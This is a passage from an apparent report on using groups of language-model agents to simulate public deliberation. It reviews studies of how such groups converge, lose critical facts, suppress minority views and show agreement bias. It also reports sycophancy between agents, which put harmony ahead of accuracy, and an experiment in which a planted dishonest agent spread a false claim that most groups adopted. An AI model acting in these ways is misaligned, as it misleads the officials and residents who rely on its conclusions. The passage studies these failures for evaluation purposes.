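The groups' different starting points explain most of the conflict. The spread is the average distance between two participants' full sets of survey answers, after standardising each item. The agents' spread began at about a third of the human figure and ended below 40% of it. The discussion had not brought the agents closer together, but they were still far more alike afterwards than people were. In the replays, by contrast, each agent received a real participant's opening position, so the agents began as far apart as the people and had room to converge.

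The measures also differ in scope, since a replay compares one stance while the spread covers every consideration and every policy ranking. Suppose two agents differ by 3 points in their support for the renovation and give identical ratings to ten considerations. The distance between them is 3. If they end with the same level of support but differ by 1 point on each consideration, the distance rises to √10, or about 3.2.

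Starting close together explains why agents had little room to converge, but not why they moved apart. Random noise may be one cause. Before the second survey, the prompt includes each agent's earlier answers and an instruction to review the discussion and update them. If each agent changes a few ratings more or less at random, the squared distance between agents grows by a fixed amount, which raises the distance itself more in a group that starts close together. The rise from 6.51 to 6.77 adds about 3.4 to the squared distance. Adding the same amount to the human groups would increase their spread by only 0.09, which would be hard to notice beside a fall of 1.21. Comparing these groups with the ones that answered twice without talking would show how much of the increase came from discussion.

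It is unclear why the agents' answers to the first survey differed at all. Flechtner set the temperature to zero, so agents with the same model and instructions should have answered identically. Hosted models often vary slightly even at that setting, which may account for some of the spread, but Flechtner does not explain it. If much of the spread is noise, the agents' perspectives differed by even less than a third of the human amount. Mixed-model groups, which have a real source of difference, started with a spread of about 9.5, roughly half the human figure, and followed the same course.

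*Beyond Polarization* found that groups of people who deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others, while the control groups, which did not deliberate, consistently converged. Part of the fall in Flechtner's human figures may therefore have happened even without discussion. Since people sometimes diverge when they deliberate, an increase in spread among agents isn't in itself a sign that they deliberate badly.

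### Personas drawn from real participants

The agents in the main study had no personas, so their similarity could reflect their identical instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 runs, using two models and three of the topics. For each topic, a clustering program sorted the human participants into five viewpoints by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then described each viewpoint in six to eight sentences, and a second model had to recover most of the viewpoint's defining considerations from the description. Each of the five agents in a group received a different description.

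The starting spread rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 for humans. The DRI did not improve, with an estimated effect of −0.058, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.456).

The method may have overshot the human figure because of its design. It gives each viewpoint one agent, however many people held it. On energy policy, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so a view held by one participant in 29 was represented by one of the five agents. The persona descriptions could also exaggerate views. One group of Swiss participants rated a statement about help with insurance premiums 0.64 standard deviations above the average, which the instructions to the model writing the persona described as "rates very high". The agents therefore resembled spokespeople for five camps more than five people from the assembly.

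Flechtner also examined which kind of agreement changed. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement on policies rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. Among the agents, agreement on considerations rose by 0.066 (p = 0.039), but agreement on policies barely changed (−0.008). Flechtner concludes that agents tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, while people do the opposite.

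The numbers show that agents came to resemble one another on considerations, but not that each agent brought its considerations into line with its own preferences. If each agent had done so, the gap between the two correlations should have narrowed and the DRI should have risen.

The policy rankings may have stayed fixed for the simpler reason that the agents' personas already stated policy preferences. Flechtner clustered people on considerations alone so that agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the prompt for writing the personas also asked which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose. The persona for preserving the Fremantle bridge, for example, opposes any widening or modernisation. Agents were then told to adopt their viewpoint consistently in both the survey and the discussion.

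The pilot also weakens low starting spread as an explanation for the difference from the replays. Its agents began further apart than people and had plenty of room to converge, but their policy rankings came no closer together. This suggests that instructing agents to stick to a detailed persona can keep their views apart. Jang and colleagues similarly found that a line restating an agent's side reduced later changes of side. However, keeping agents apart did not make their disagreement more intelligible, as measured by the DRI.

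### Fifty-four models and 526 people

In a study that Flechtner summarises, Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 models, without any discussion, and compared each model's answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. A model scores well if its considerations and preferences fit together in the same way as those of the human group.

The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. But people consistently outperformed only 23 of the models, and the other 31 did about as well as people on average. So the difference between the two averages doesn't describe most of the models, and the choice of model for a simulation could matter a great deal.

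The comparison favoured the people in two ways. They answered after deliberating and hearing from experts, while the models had no transcript or briefing. Answers were also scored against other people's reasoning, so a model that linked considerations to policies coherently, but by a different logic from the assembly's, would get a low score. The result is therefore more relevant to whether a model can stand in for residents than to whether it can reason about policy.

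### Whether the index is valid for agents

If five copies of a model give identical survey answers, every correlation is 1 and so is their DRI, even before they exchange any messages. A high DRI among agents may therefore come from the shared model. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in people, who would raise the index by conforming on both considerations and preferences. They rule this out for their forums because pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent, and because people filled in the surveys in private, where conforming brings no social reward. Privacy is a weaker safeguard for agents because their second survey prompt contains the full transcript.

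Researchers could repeat the check on agents using only pairs that still disagree. The *deliberr* package also has a permutation test, which compares a group's DRI with the scores it would get if considerations and preferences were linked at random. When agents are nearly identical, giving one agent's policy ranking to another would hardly change the score, so a high DRI in such a group is weak evidence about its reasoning. Flechtner proposes that a group must pass on talk quality, DRI and diversity together, and treats even that as necessary for deliberation but not proof of it.

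The index is also sensitive to small changes when agents are this similar. Suppose five agents rank five policies and give identical answers to everything, and then one agent swaps two neighbouring policies. Its ranking correlates at 0.9 with each of the others, and the group's DRI falls from 1 to 0.92. That drop is nearly three times the average gain in Flechtner's study. Averaging over hundreds of runs removes much of this noise, but an official who ran a single simulation could learn little from a change of that size.

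Flechtner's agents had only two rounds, whereas assemblies usually last for days. More rounds might help, though Niemeyer and colleagues found no positive effect of duration in human forums. Early group-building helped people most, and Flechtner's agents had no equivalent because the normative prompt supplied its principles in advance. The models all date from late 2025 and were not specially trained for deliberation, so newer or specially trained models may do better. In the comparison of 54 models, however, the latest reasoning models did not systematically outperform the others.

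## Facts and concerns missing from the final agreement

The Deliberative Reason Index depends on a fixed list of considerations, so it can't register a fact that agents stopped mentioning or a concern that never made the list. In the housing dispute, for example, the right to return disappeared from the text, and people renting without a lease had no agent. Researchers can detect the omitted right by tracking what the agents knew at the start, but they need information from outside the simulation to find the absent tenants.

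### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described what is now called the hidden-profile problem, in which groups tend to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one member knows. In a hidden-profile task, the shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes apparent only when members pool the facts they hold individually. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information far more than unique information, and found the correct solution less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

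Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for groups of agents. In one, four agents choose between three places to take refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each know part of the reason to avoid the tunnel to East Town. The right answer is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

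On three tasks, including this one, discussion raised the share of people with the right answer from 12.5% to 38.5%, and the share of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%. The gains were similar, but when given all the facts from the start, 73.3% of agents and 60.4% of people were right. After discussion, the agents therefore fell further short of what they could have achieved.

Over all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. Scores before discussion were low partly because Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate most of the tasks and kept only those that its agents rarely solved with partial information. The small improvement from discussion is more informative, though it varied widely between models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro groups reached 67.1%.

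The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Asking agents to share all their information was much less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7% on the three original tasks. A short procedure worked better, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0% on the 18 tasks. Each agent named one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, and the group voted after two such rounds.

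Adding agents did not help. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks. Telling one agent in four to dissent doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Following facts through a discussion

A dispute over values has no correct answer, but some participants know relevant facts that others don't. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked such facts in *The Deliberative Illusion* with a framework called DelibTrace.

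GPT-5 first splits the background of an issue into atomic facts, which are short statements that a reader can understand and check individually. It merges facts that overlap and marks a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone interprets the issue or answers a yes-or-no question about it. An average news story yields about 16 facts, eight of them critical. GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four partly overlapping perspectives, none of which contains all the facts.

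Each agent receives one perspective and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes an opening post that mentions all its facts. In each of three rounds, it reads the posts of the agents linked to it and rewrites its view as one paragraph. After every round, GPT-5 lists the facts that each post still contains and classifies the post as a yes or a no.

Wan and colleagues measure retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

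J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

group retention = J(∪ B_i, ∪ B̂_i)

agent retention = (1/N) Σ J(B_i, B̂_i)

Here B_i is the set of facts that agent i started with, B̂_i is the set of facts in its current post, and N is the number of agents. Suppose the union's agent starts with facts 1, 2 and 3 and the owners' agent with facts 3, 4 and 5. By the last round, the union's post contains facts 2 and 4, and the owners' post contains only fact 4. Two of the five facts still appear in at least one post, so group retention is 0.4. The agents' individual scores are 1/4 and 1/3, which average 0.29.

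Agent retention is a flawed measure of loss because it falls when an agent takes up new facts. If the union's agent had kept its three facts and also taken up facts 4 and 5, its score would be only 0.6. Group retention doesn't have this problem.

Stance entropy measures how divided the group is:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

where p(s) is the share of agents giving answer s. When five agents split three to two, H is 0.67. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, and unanimity gives 0. Since the only answers are yes and no, GPT-5 has to count an agent that endorses a phased pilot, or says it is unsure, as one or the other.

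### How much the groups lost

Wan and colleagues tested groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents on 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 1,044 news stories. The opening posts contained nearly all the assigned facts. They report that after three rounds, the groups had lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts, and stance entropy had also fallen. Qwen groups lost the least and GPT-4.1 groups the most. Individual agents' scores fell by 60.5% to 84.8%, but some of that fall reflects facts they picked up from other agents.

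Agents lose some facts by rewriting their own text. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that never saw another agent's posts lost 19.2% of critical facts in three rounds, compared with 67.8% when every agent read all the others' posts. Most of the loss therefore depended on reading other agents' posts.

That comparison doesn't show that agents dropped facts to reach agreement. After the opening post, an agent's prompt contains the question, its previous post and the other agents' posts, but not its original facts, so a fact missing from every post in one round is unlikely to return. An agent that reads several posts also has more material to fit into one paragraph. GPT-4.1 may also tend to write less, since its summaries of unrelated news articles averaged 87 words, against 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. Including the original fact list in the prompt every round would show how much of the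 loss comes from leaving it out.

### Summary and harmful loss

Every summary leaves things out, so a low retention score isn't necessarily a fault. It matters little if the housing agents stop mentioning how many floors the blocks have, but if they stop mentioning that the right to return covers only leases signed before a certain date, a reader may think every tenant can come back.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the surviving facts with the full list and judge whether they would significantly mislead a reader. Between the first and third rounds, the share of misleading sets rose from 31.0% to 64.5% for the moral dilemmas and from 33.9% to 58.4% for the news stories. Lower retention was associated with more misleading sets, but the correlations were only −0.26 and −0.31, so which facts disappear also matters. The surviving facts were on average more abstract than the lost ones.

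For the facts that every agent still mentioned, the misleading share was about 90% or higher in all three rounds. This is weaker evidence of loss, because the agents had few facts in common from the start. The study would also be more persuasive with a baseline, such as a summary of the same length by a single model that had all the facts. If that summary misled readers as often, the cause would be brevity rather than the discussion.

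Another test used only moral dilemmas on which nearly all human judges agreed and which a single model with the full background answered correctly. The group's majority vote was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. Because of this selection, the group could only match the single model or do worse, and some of its errors would probably have occurred even if no facts had been lost.

All of these measurements rely on GPT-5's judgement, including the majority vote, which counts the answers GPT-5 read from the agents' posts. Human annotators agreed with its labels 98.0% of the time on stances, 90.0% on whether a post contained the assigned facts, and 76.7% on which facts were critical. They also often disagreed with one another about which facts were critical. GPT-5 was told to count a partly supported fact as absent, so if "eighteen months in temporary flats" became "a long displacement", the fact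 would count as lost even though some of its meaning survived.

Model judges do better on some tasks than on others. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), a model judge matched human labels in 93% of comparisons of whether two arguments overlapped, but matched an author's stance labels for only 14 of 20 essays. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), general-purpose models' ratings of public opinion summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. Looking for a particular fact in a paragraph is a narrower task than rating a summary, so DelibTrace's retention figures are probably more reliable than its judgments of what is misleading.

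### Stubborn agents, mixed groups and a dishonest agent

Telling agents to hold on to their original view kept stance entropy much higher but hardly changed how many facts remained in the final agreement. A group can therefore stay divided and still lose facts relevant to the dispute, so even when a simulation ends in a split vote, researchers need to check which facts are missing.

On the news stories, groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8% of critical facts, while groups of three GPT versions retained 35.7%. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss of facts, but replacing models that retain few facts may matter more than mixing models. In fully connected groups running on one model, GPT-4.1 retained 32.2%, Gemini 64.8% and Qwen 71.5%. The mixed groups did little better than the 56.2% average of these three, and worse than groups running only Gemini or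 only Qwen.

In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false claim about the news story and an answer opposed to everyone else's. GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as false when it had the full article, but 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the claim. Groups that adopted it early dropped it in only 12.6% of cases. Critical-fact retention fell to 19.3%, from 32.2% for news without the dishonest agent. The paper gives the earlier figure as 46.5%, but that matches its result for the moral dilemmas.

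### Agreement with the model's direct answer

Wan and colleagues also asked the underlying model each question directly. The group's majority matched the model's answer in 58.7% to 75.6% of cases, depending on the model, the network and the kind of issue. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's prior anchors the groups.

On a yes-or-no question, two unrelated answers match half the time if each is equally likely to be yes or no. If both the model and the groups say yes 70% of the time, they match by chance in 58% of cases, which is close to the lowest match rate observed. If the model's direct answer determines the group's answer in a share d of cases and a fair coin toss determines it in the rest, the match rate is d + (1 − d)/2, and the observed range implies that d is between 17% and 51%. The model also had the full background when it answered, so a match can mean that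 both answers followed from the facts.

A moderate match rate is compatible with Yang's finding that agents average their opinions on debatable claims. Agents with opposed assigned answers would end up near the middle, where a slight lean in the model could decide between yes and no. The randomised-start test could separate the two influences, but DelibTrace did not vary the opening split in that way.

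How firmly a persona states its position may also explain why some studies find a strong prior and others don't. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. In all five models tested, agents with personas firmly committed to one side always stayed on that side when they answered alone. In discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides, so the model's prior alone can't have moved them.

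With a panel of more mixed opinions, the Claude Opus 5 agents converged whether or not they talked. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. Yet of the formulas that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tried, Friedkin and Johnsen's averaging formula fitted those discussions best. An averaging formula can evidently fit well even when agents would have converged without discussion. The agents in DelibTrace may be more like this panel, because only the instructions for the opening post state their assigned answer.

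### Positions held by a minority

A position held by few agents can also disappear during discussion. Batra and colleagues tested agents on questions with a known answer. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with every agent on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) notes that members who are right can convince the rest even when outnumbered. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 2.6% to 6.4% of audits, depending on the dataset. That range appears to cover all audited discussions, whereas the 76% figure covers only questions that began with a wrong majority.

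The outcome depended heavily on the model when agents discussed a question without a known answer. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Most agents strongly disagreed at first, while a minority of 30 or 10 strongly agreed. The researchers also varied how often agents had links to others who started on the same side.

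Gemma agents hardly changed their positions, and a 90–10 split stayed close to 90–10 in every network. Llama agents often drifted towards agreement. Even with a minority of ten, "agree" became the most common position when links ran only between the two camps. In that network, the 90 agents in the majority received arguments only from the ten in the minority. When links ran only within camps, the majority position prevailed.

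Telling agents how their neighbours' opinions were divided helped the minority side. Among Llama agents, a minority of ten made its opinion, "agree", dominant in every network except the fully segregated one. A minority of 30 prevailed only where most links ran between the camps. Gemma agents also began to change their opinions, but a minority of ten grew substantially only when every link ran between the camps.

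Because the minority always held the affirmative view, the study doesn't establish that small groups of agents are persuasive. Llama agents drifted towards "agree" even from an even split, so they may tend to agree with statements. An opposing minority, like the tenants' union, might be much less persuasive. The study used one question, two small models and a single network for each level of mixing.

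Minority views can also be underrepresented after a discussion, when a model summarises it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, models summarised 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions. A trained scoring model rated the summaries as less representative of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than of everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for the question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for the question about how AI changes life. These gaps are small, but randomly dividing the opinions in a control test produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

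### Concerns that nobody supplied

DelibTrace takes its facts from the background text, and no test that does this can detect a concern the text omits. For example, if the city's briefing doesn't mention people who rent rooms without a lease, the agents can retain every fact in it, preserve a lively disagreement and still endorse a plan that leaves those people homeless.

One remedy is to collect considerations from people, through interviews, complaints and public meetings, and check which of them appear in the simulation. A list written by a model is a poor substitute. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments by GPT-5-mini with real public comments on 558 proposed US regulations. The model asked for modifications in 85.9% of cases, compared with 43.8% for people, and opposed the proposal in 5.1%, compared with 30.4%. "A phased pilot with safeguards" is the sort of modification such a model would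 request. Arguments from values such as fairness or public health made up 4.5% of the model's arguments and 26.6% of people's. Fewer than 1% of the model's arguments came from personal experience.

A long list of considerations from a model may still not reflect what people care about. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer one, yet 29.6% of people wanted their data deleted, while only 11.1% of model answers called for deletion. In *Synthetic Founders* (2025), simulated startup founders raised risks that the human founders had not mentioned, but missed some of the humans' concerns. Simulation can therefore add to a list of considerations collected from people, but can't replace it.

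A concern can disappear again when a model analyses the interviews. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers identified nine themes, a third of which appeared in neither GPT-4o analysis. The humans gave more weight to emotional distress and personal context. There is also no standard score for this kind of omission because, as Jang and colleagues point out, the benchmarks available to them measure opinions, not arguments or perspectives.

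The official also has to reach the informal tenants, whom the simulation missed. A consultation advertised to leaseholders would miss them too, but door-to-door visits or a local housing charity might find them. Some systems search for affected groups automatically, but the official must also compare their findings with what people report.

### Adding or removing a stakeholder

If the official suspects that a group is missing, they can rerun the simulation to see whether its absence mattered. The official adds a sixth agent for the informal tenants, keeps the model, facts and instructions the same, and runs both versions enough times to see how much identical runs vary. They should compare the final text and the considerations mentioned as well as the votes. Since a larger group may share information less well, they should also run a control version in which the sixth agent duplicates an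 existing role, such as a second neighbour.

If a promise to rehouse people without leases appears only when the informal tenants have an agent, the original agreement depended on leaving those tenants out. Removing an agent can also test whether it influenced the agreement. If the final text stays the same without the union's agent, that agent endorsed the agreement but didn't change it.

*AGORA* reran one transit-planning process with eight kinds of meeting, including ones dominated by affluent older residents, by car owners and by people who depend on public transport. The average cost and service of the resulting plans barely differed. This could mean that the process was fair to people who weren't there, or that the agents' contributions had little effect. The outcome measures were also broad, and *AGORA* cautions that who attends can change which concerns get priority even when the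 plans perform alike.

Including a group doesn't guarantee a plan that serves it. On the smaller of two test networks, without rules for rejecting unfair plans, the plans from meetings dominated by people dependent on public transport left a median of 2.2% of travel demand unserved. This was the highest figure for any kind of meeting, though the differences between kinds of meeting weren't statistically significant.

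An added agent may also stop representing its group. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) measured differences between agents with three roles in healthcare management. Before discussion, all 12 comparisons between roles showed the expected differences. After the agents exchanged arguments, one comparison still did, eight showed differences indistinguishable from zero, and three had reversed, although the role descriptions stayed in the instructions throughout. The official should therefore ask the sixth agent privately, before and after the discussion, whether people without leases would keep a home under the plan.

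### Allowing new options

A fixed ballot can hide a group's concern even when an agent represents that group. Suppose the agents can choose full renovation, a phased pilot or no renovation. The informal tenants' agent would probably vote for no renovation because that keeps people in their rooms, but its vote would look the same as a vote from neighbours who object to the noise.

Letting agents propose options before they vote would test whether their agreement depends on which options are on the ballot. The sixth agent might propose that the city register everyone living in the blocks, with or without a lease, and rehouse them before work starts. If the other agents then rank this above the phased pilot, they had agreed on the pilot partly because the ballot lacked this option.

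The new option would still be a model's guess at what informal tenants want. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) used simulated stakeholders to list the risks of AI companions, and it warns that such agents may miss or misrepresent harms rooted in cultural, emotional or marginalised perspectives. People who rent without a lease may fear that a register would expose them to their landlord or to the authorities. An agent told only that these tenants want to stay housed could easily recommend the register without raising that fear.

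## Experiments on why agents change their answers

Persuasion, conformity or simple reconsideration could each explain the union agent's final vote. Researchers can separate these causes by restarting an agent from its first answer several times and changing only what it reads next.

### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues used this design on 1,040 multiple-choice questions, out of 4,900, on which their five GPT-4o agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their 5,200 answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer once they could see what the others had chosen.

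A simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the influence of peers. Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' answers, but 1,342 of those had also changed without peers. Only 960 changes, the ones counted in the 29.3% figure, passed the stricter test.

The control is sensitive to wording. On graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Hao and colleagues re-asked each agent alone only once, so some of the 960 answers might have changed on a second attempt without any peers, which would make the 29.3% rate too high. The rate could also be too low, because the test excludes any agent that changed its answer when alone, even if peers would have influenced it.

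Models differ more in how often they change their answers when alone than in how often they conform to peers. Alone, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12%. For the answers each model kept when alone, the published counts imply that Qwen adopted a peer's answer about 39% of the time and DeepSeek about 22%. Seeing peers' answers seemed to make Qwen more stable, as it then changed only 48% of its answers.

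### Corrections, errors and an unchanged vote

Of the 960 switches to a peer's answer, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents that changed their answers on their own made 727 corrections and 452 new errors. This is a better ratio of corrections to new errors, although the two sets of changes involved different cases.

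Agents were selective about copying their peers. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose own answers had equal support. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents that started out wrong adopted it 33% of the time. Agents that started out right adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time. The agents could not see any arguments in this version, so some may have recognised the right answer when they saw it.

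However, the number of peers who agreed with an agent made a large difference. Agents with a right answer adopted a wrong one in 6% of cases when three of their four peers agreed with them, and in 68% when none did. When agents with no support could also read their peers' reasoning, they gave up their right answer in 96% of cases. There were only 98 such cases, but the result suggests that an agent speaking alone for a minority in a simulation may abandon its position.

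| What agents saw before answering again | Individual answers right, disputed questions | Majority vote right, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Nothing from peers | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

The agents gave about 190 more right answers after reading peers' reasoning than after reconsidering alone, but their majority vote was right equally often. On 107 questions, the vote was right only when the agents read peers' reasoning, and on another 107 it was right only when they reconsidered alone.

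The result of a vote can stay the same while many agents improve. If three agents are right and two are wrong, the vote is already right, so correcting the two doesn't change the result. If instead one of the three switches to the wrong answer the other two gave, the vote becomes wrong. Exchanging reasoning also used 57% more tokens than having each agent reconsider alone.

### Explanations that explain nothing

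An agent that changes its answer only after reading an explanation may not be responding to the reasons it gives. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing an agent a wrong answer from one peer and varying the text that came with it.

| Text from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
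| General text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures are the shares of agents that adopted the wrong answer. Text with no relevant content made GPT-4o more likely to adopt it and DeepSeek less likely. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already proved easy to mislead, so these shares are not estimates for ordinary discussions. The length of the longer messages may also have had an effect by itself.

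In all three models, a specific false argument was more effective than general text at changing agents' answers. Agents therefore respond to a message's content, but a changed answer is not evidence that the argument is sound.

### Sycophancy between agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. Conformity is broader, since it also includes cases where an agent adopts a peer's answer because it treats that answer as evidence.

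Yao and colleagues begin with disputes in which at least one agent has the right answer. Their disagreement collapse rate is

disputes that don't end with every agent right / all such disputes.

Two Llama agents answering common-sense questions scored 86.4%. But two agents that never changed their answers would score 100%, so a high score can reflect stubbornness as well as sycophancy. Groups of three agents without a judge scored between 27% and 52%.

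The researchers also varied agents' agreeableness directly, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" who argues independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Groups of only highly agreeable agents performed worst, and groups that mixed the two types performed best. Instructing agents to be agreeable can therefore hurt a group's performance, but this doesn't show that agents without such instructions change their answers for the same reason.

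Bertalanič and Fortuna tested how much agents' agreement increases when they read one another's reasoning. Teams of ten copies of one small model revised their answers in three ways: after reading one another's reasoning (debate), alone, or after reading solutions to unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic problems, the share of Qwen agents giving the most common answer was 83.5% after debate, 73.0% after revising alone and 71.4% after reading unrelated solutions. The team's vote was right 58.8%, 61.0% and 63.2% of the time, respectively. Compared with revising alone, debate therefore raised agreement by about ten points but did not improve accuracy.

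Agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, with the highest rate in Qwen teams answering questions in subjects such as physics and logic. This rate also needs to be compared with a baseline without debate. Agreement in those teams was 90.1% after debate, but it was already 81.7% when the agents revised alone.

Reading peers' reasoning can also reduce agreement. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning. Agreement fell to 42.3%, compared with 55.2% when agents revised alone, and the team's accuracy was 20.7% instead of 48.3%. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, so the vote often failed to select it.

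Bertalanič and Fortuna's six results don't support their claim that adoption of the majority's answer is the strongest predictor of such losses. Across the six, the correlation between adoption and loss is about −0.6, and Ministral's arithmetic teams had the largest loss and the lowest rate of adoption. Both studies attribute sycophancy partly to training that rewards agreeable answers, but neither tested a model without that training.

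### Telling agents to be right

If agents give up right answers to get along, telling them that only accuracy counts should help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tried this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three small models. Debate had lowered the accuracy of the majority vote on common-sense questions in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, but raised it on school mathematics in six of the ten.

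The new prompt promised agents a fixed payoff for each right answer and told them to maximise their total. The idea came from political science, where paying people for right answers reduces partisan bias in what they report. The prompt did not significantly reduce how often agents changed right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they did so more often.

One explanation is that the agents were already trying to be right. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between agreeing with a group to fit in and treating its answers as evidence. A reward for accuracy should discourage people from agreeing just to fit in, but it gives them no reason to ignore evidence. Wynn and colleagues also found that agents gave up correct answers most often when no peer agreed with them, which is compatible with both motives.

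The experiment is a weak test of incentives because the agents only received a sentence describing a payoff, not the payoff itself. Both prompts also included a request for an updated answer, which may have encouraged the agents to change their answers.

Hao and colleagues tried to prevent harmful changes by predicting which agents would adopt a peer's answer and telling them to think independently. Among the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The intervention worked only when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were already right, which raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk.

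### Agreeing with opposite statements

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, reject the explanation that agents converge through blind conformity. They simulated debates about the puzzle of the rebuilt ship, which was also used in the later experiments with minorities of 10 and 30 agents. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues describe the method in an earlier draft of the study. Each of 140 agents held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could change its own opinion by at most one step.

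Agents were more likely to accept an opinion that was more favourable to the statement than their own. For example, an agent at 2 listening to one at 5 was more likely to move than an agent at 5 listening to one at 2. If agents copied indiscriminately, both would be equally likely to move, so this asymmetry is good evidence against indiscriminate copying. In a version where agents moved at random, they did not converge.

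But asymmetry isn't evidence that agents responded to better reasons. Some groups debated the statement that the ship remains the same, and others the statement that it becomes different. Groups of Mistral agents ended up agreeing with whichever statement they received. Since the statements contradict each other, better reasons can't explain both results.

Mistral's behaviour looks more like agreement bias, a tendency to endorse whatever statement is under discussion. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects* (2025) distinguishes this from topic bias, which comes from the model's prior on the subject. Groups of Llama agents agreed that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different. These two answers are consistent with each other and could reflect topic bias.

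That exception may not be reliable. In the first preprint of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) reported that groups of both models ended up agreeing with both statements. They also named agreeableness and sycophancy as the agents' main characteristics, which they deny in the published version. This disagreement is largely about what to call a one-sided readiness to accept opinions.

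According to the preprint, almost half of the persuading agents' messages contained fallacies of relevance, in which the premises don't support the conclusion. In the published version, fallacies measurably influenced changes of opinion. Persuasion in this study therefore means only that a message had an effect, whether or not it gave good reasons.

An official can check for agreement bias by running the housing simulation twice, once on a proposal to renovate the blocks and once on a proposal to leave them as they are. If the agents endorse both, the official can't learn anything about the renovation from their agreement.

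### Who speaks first

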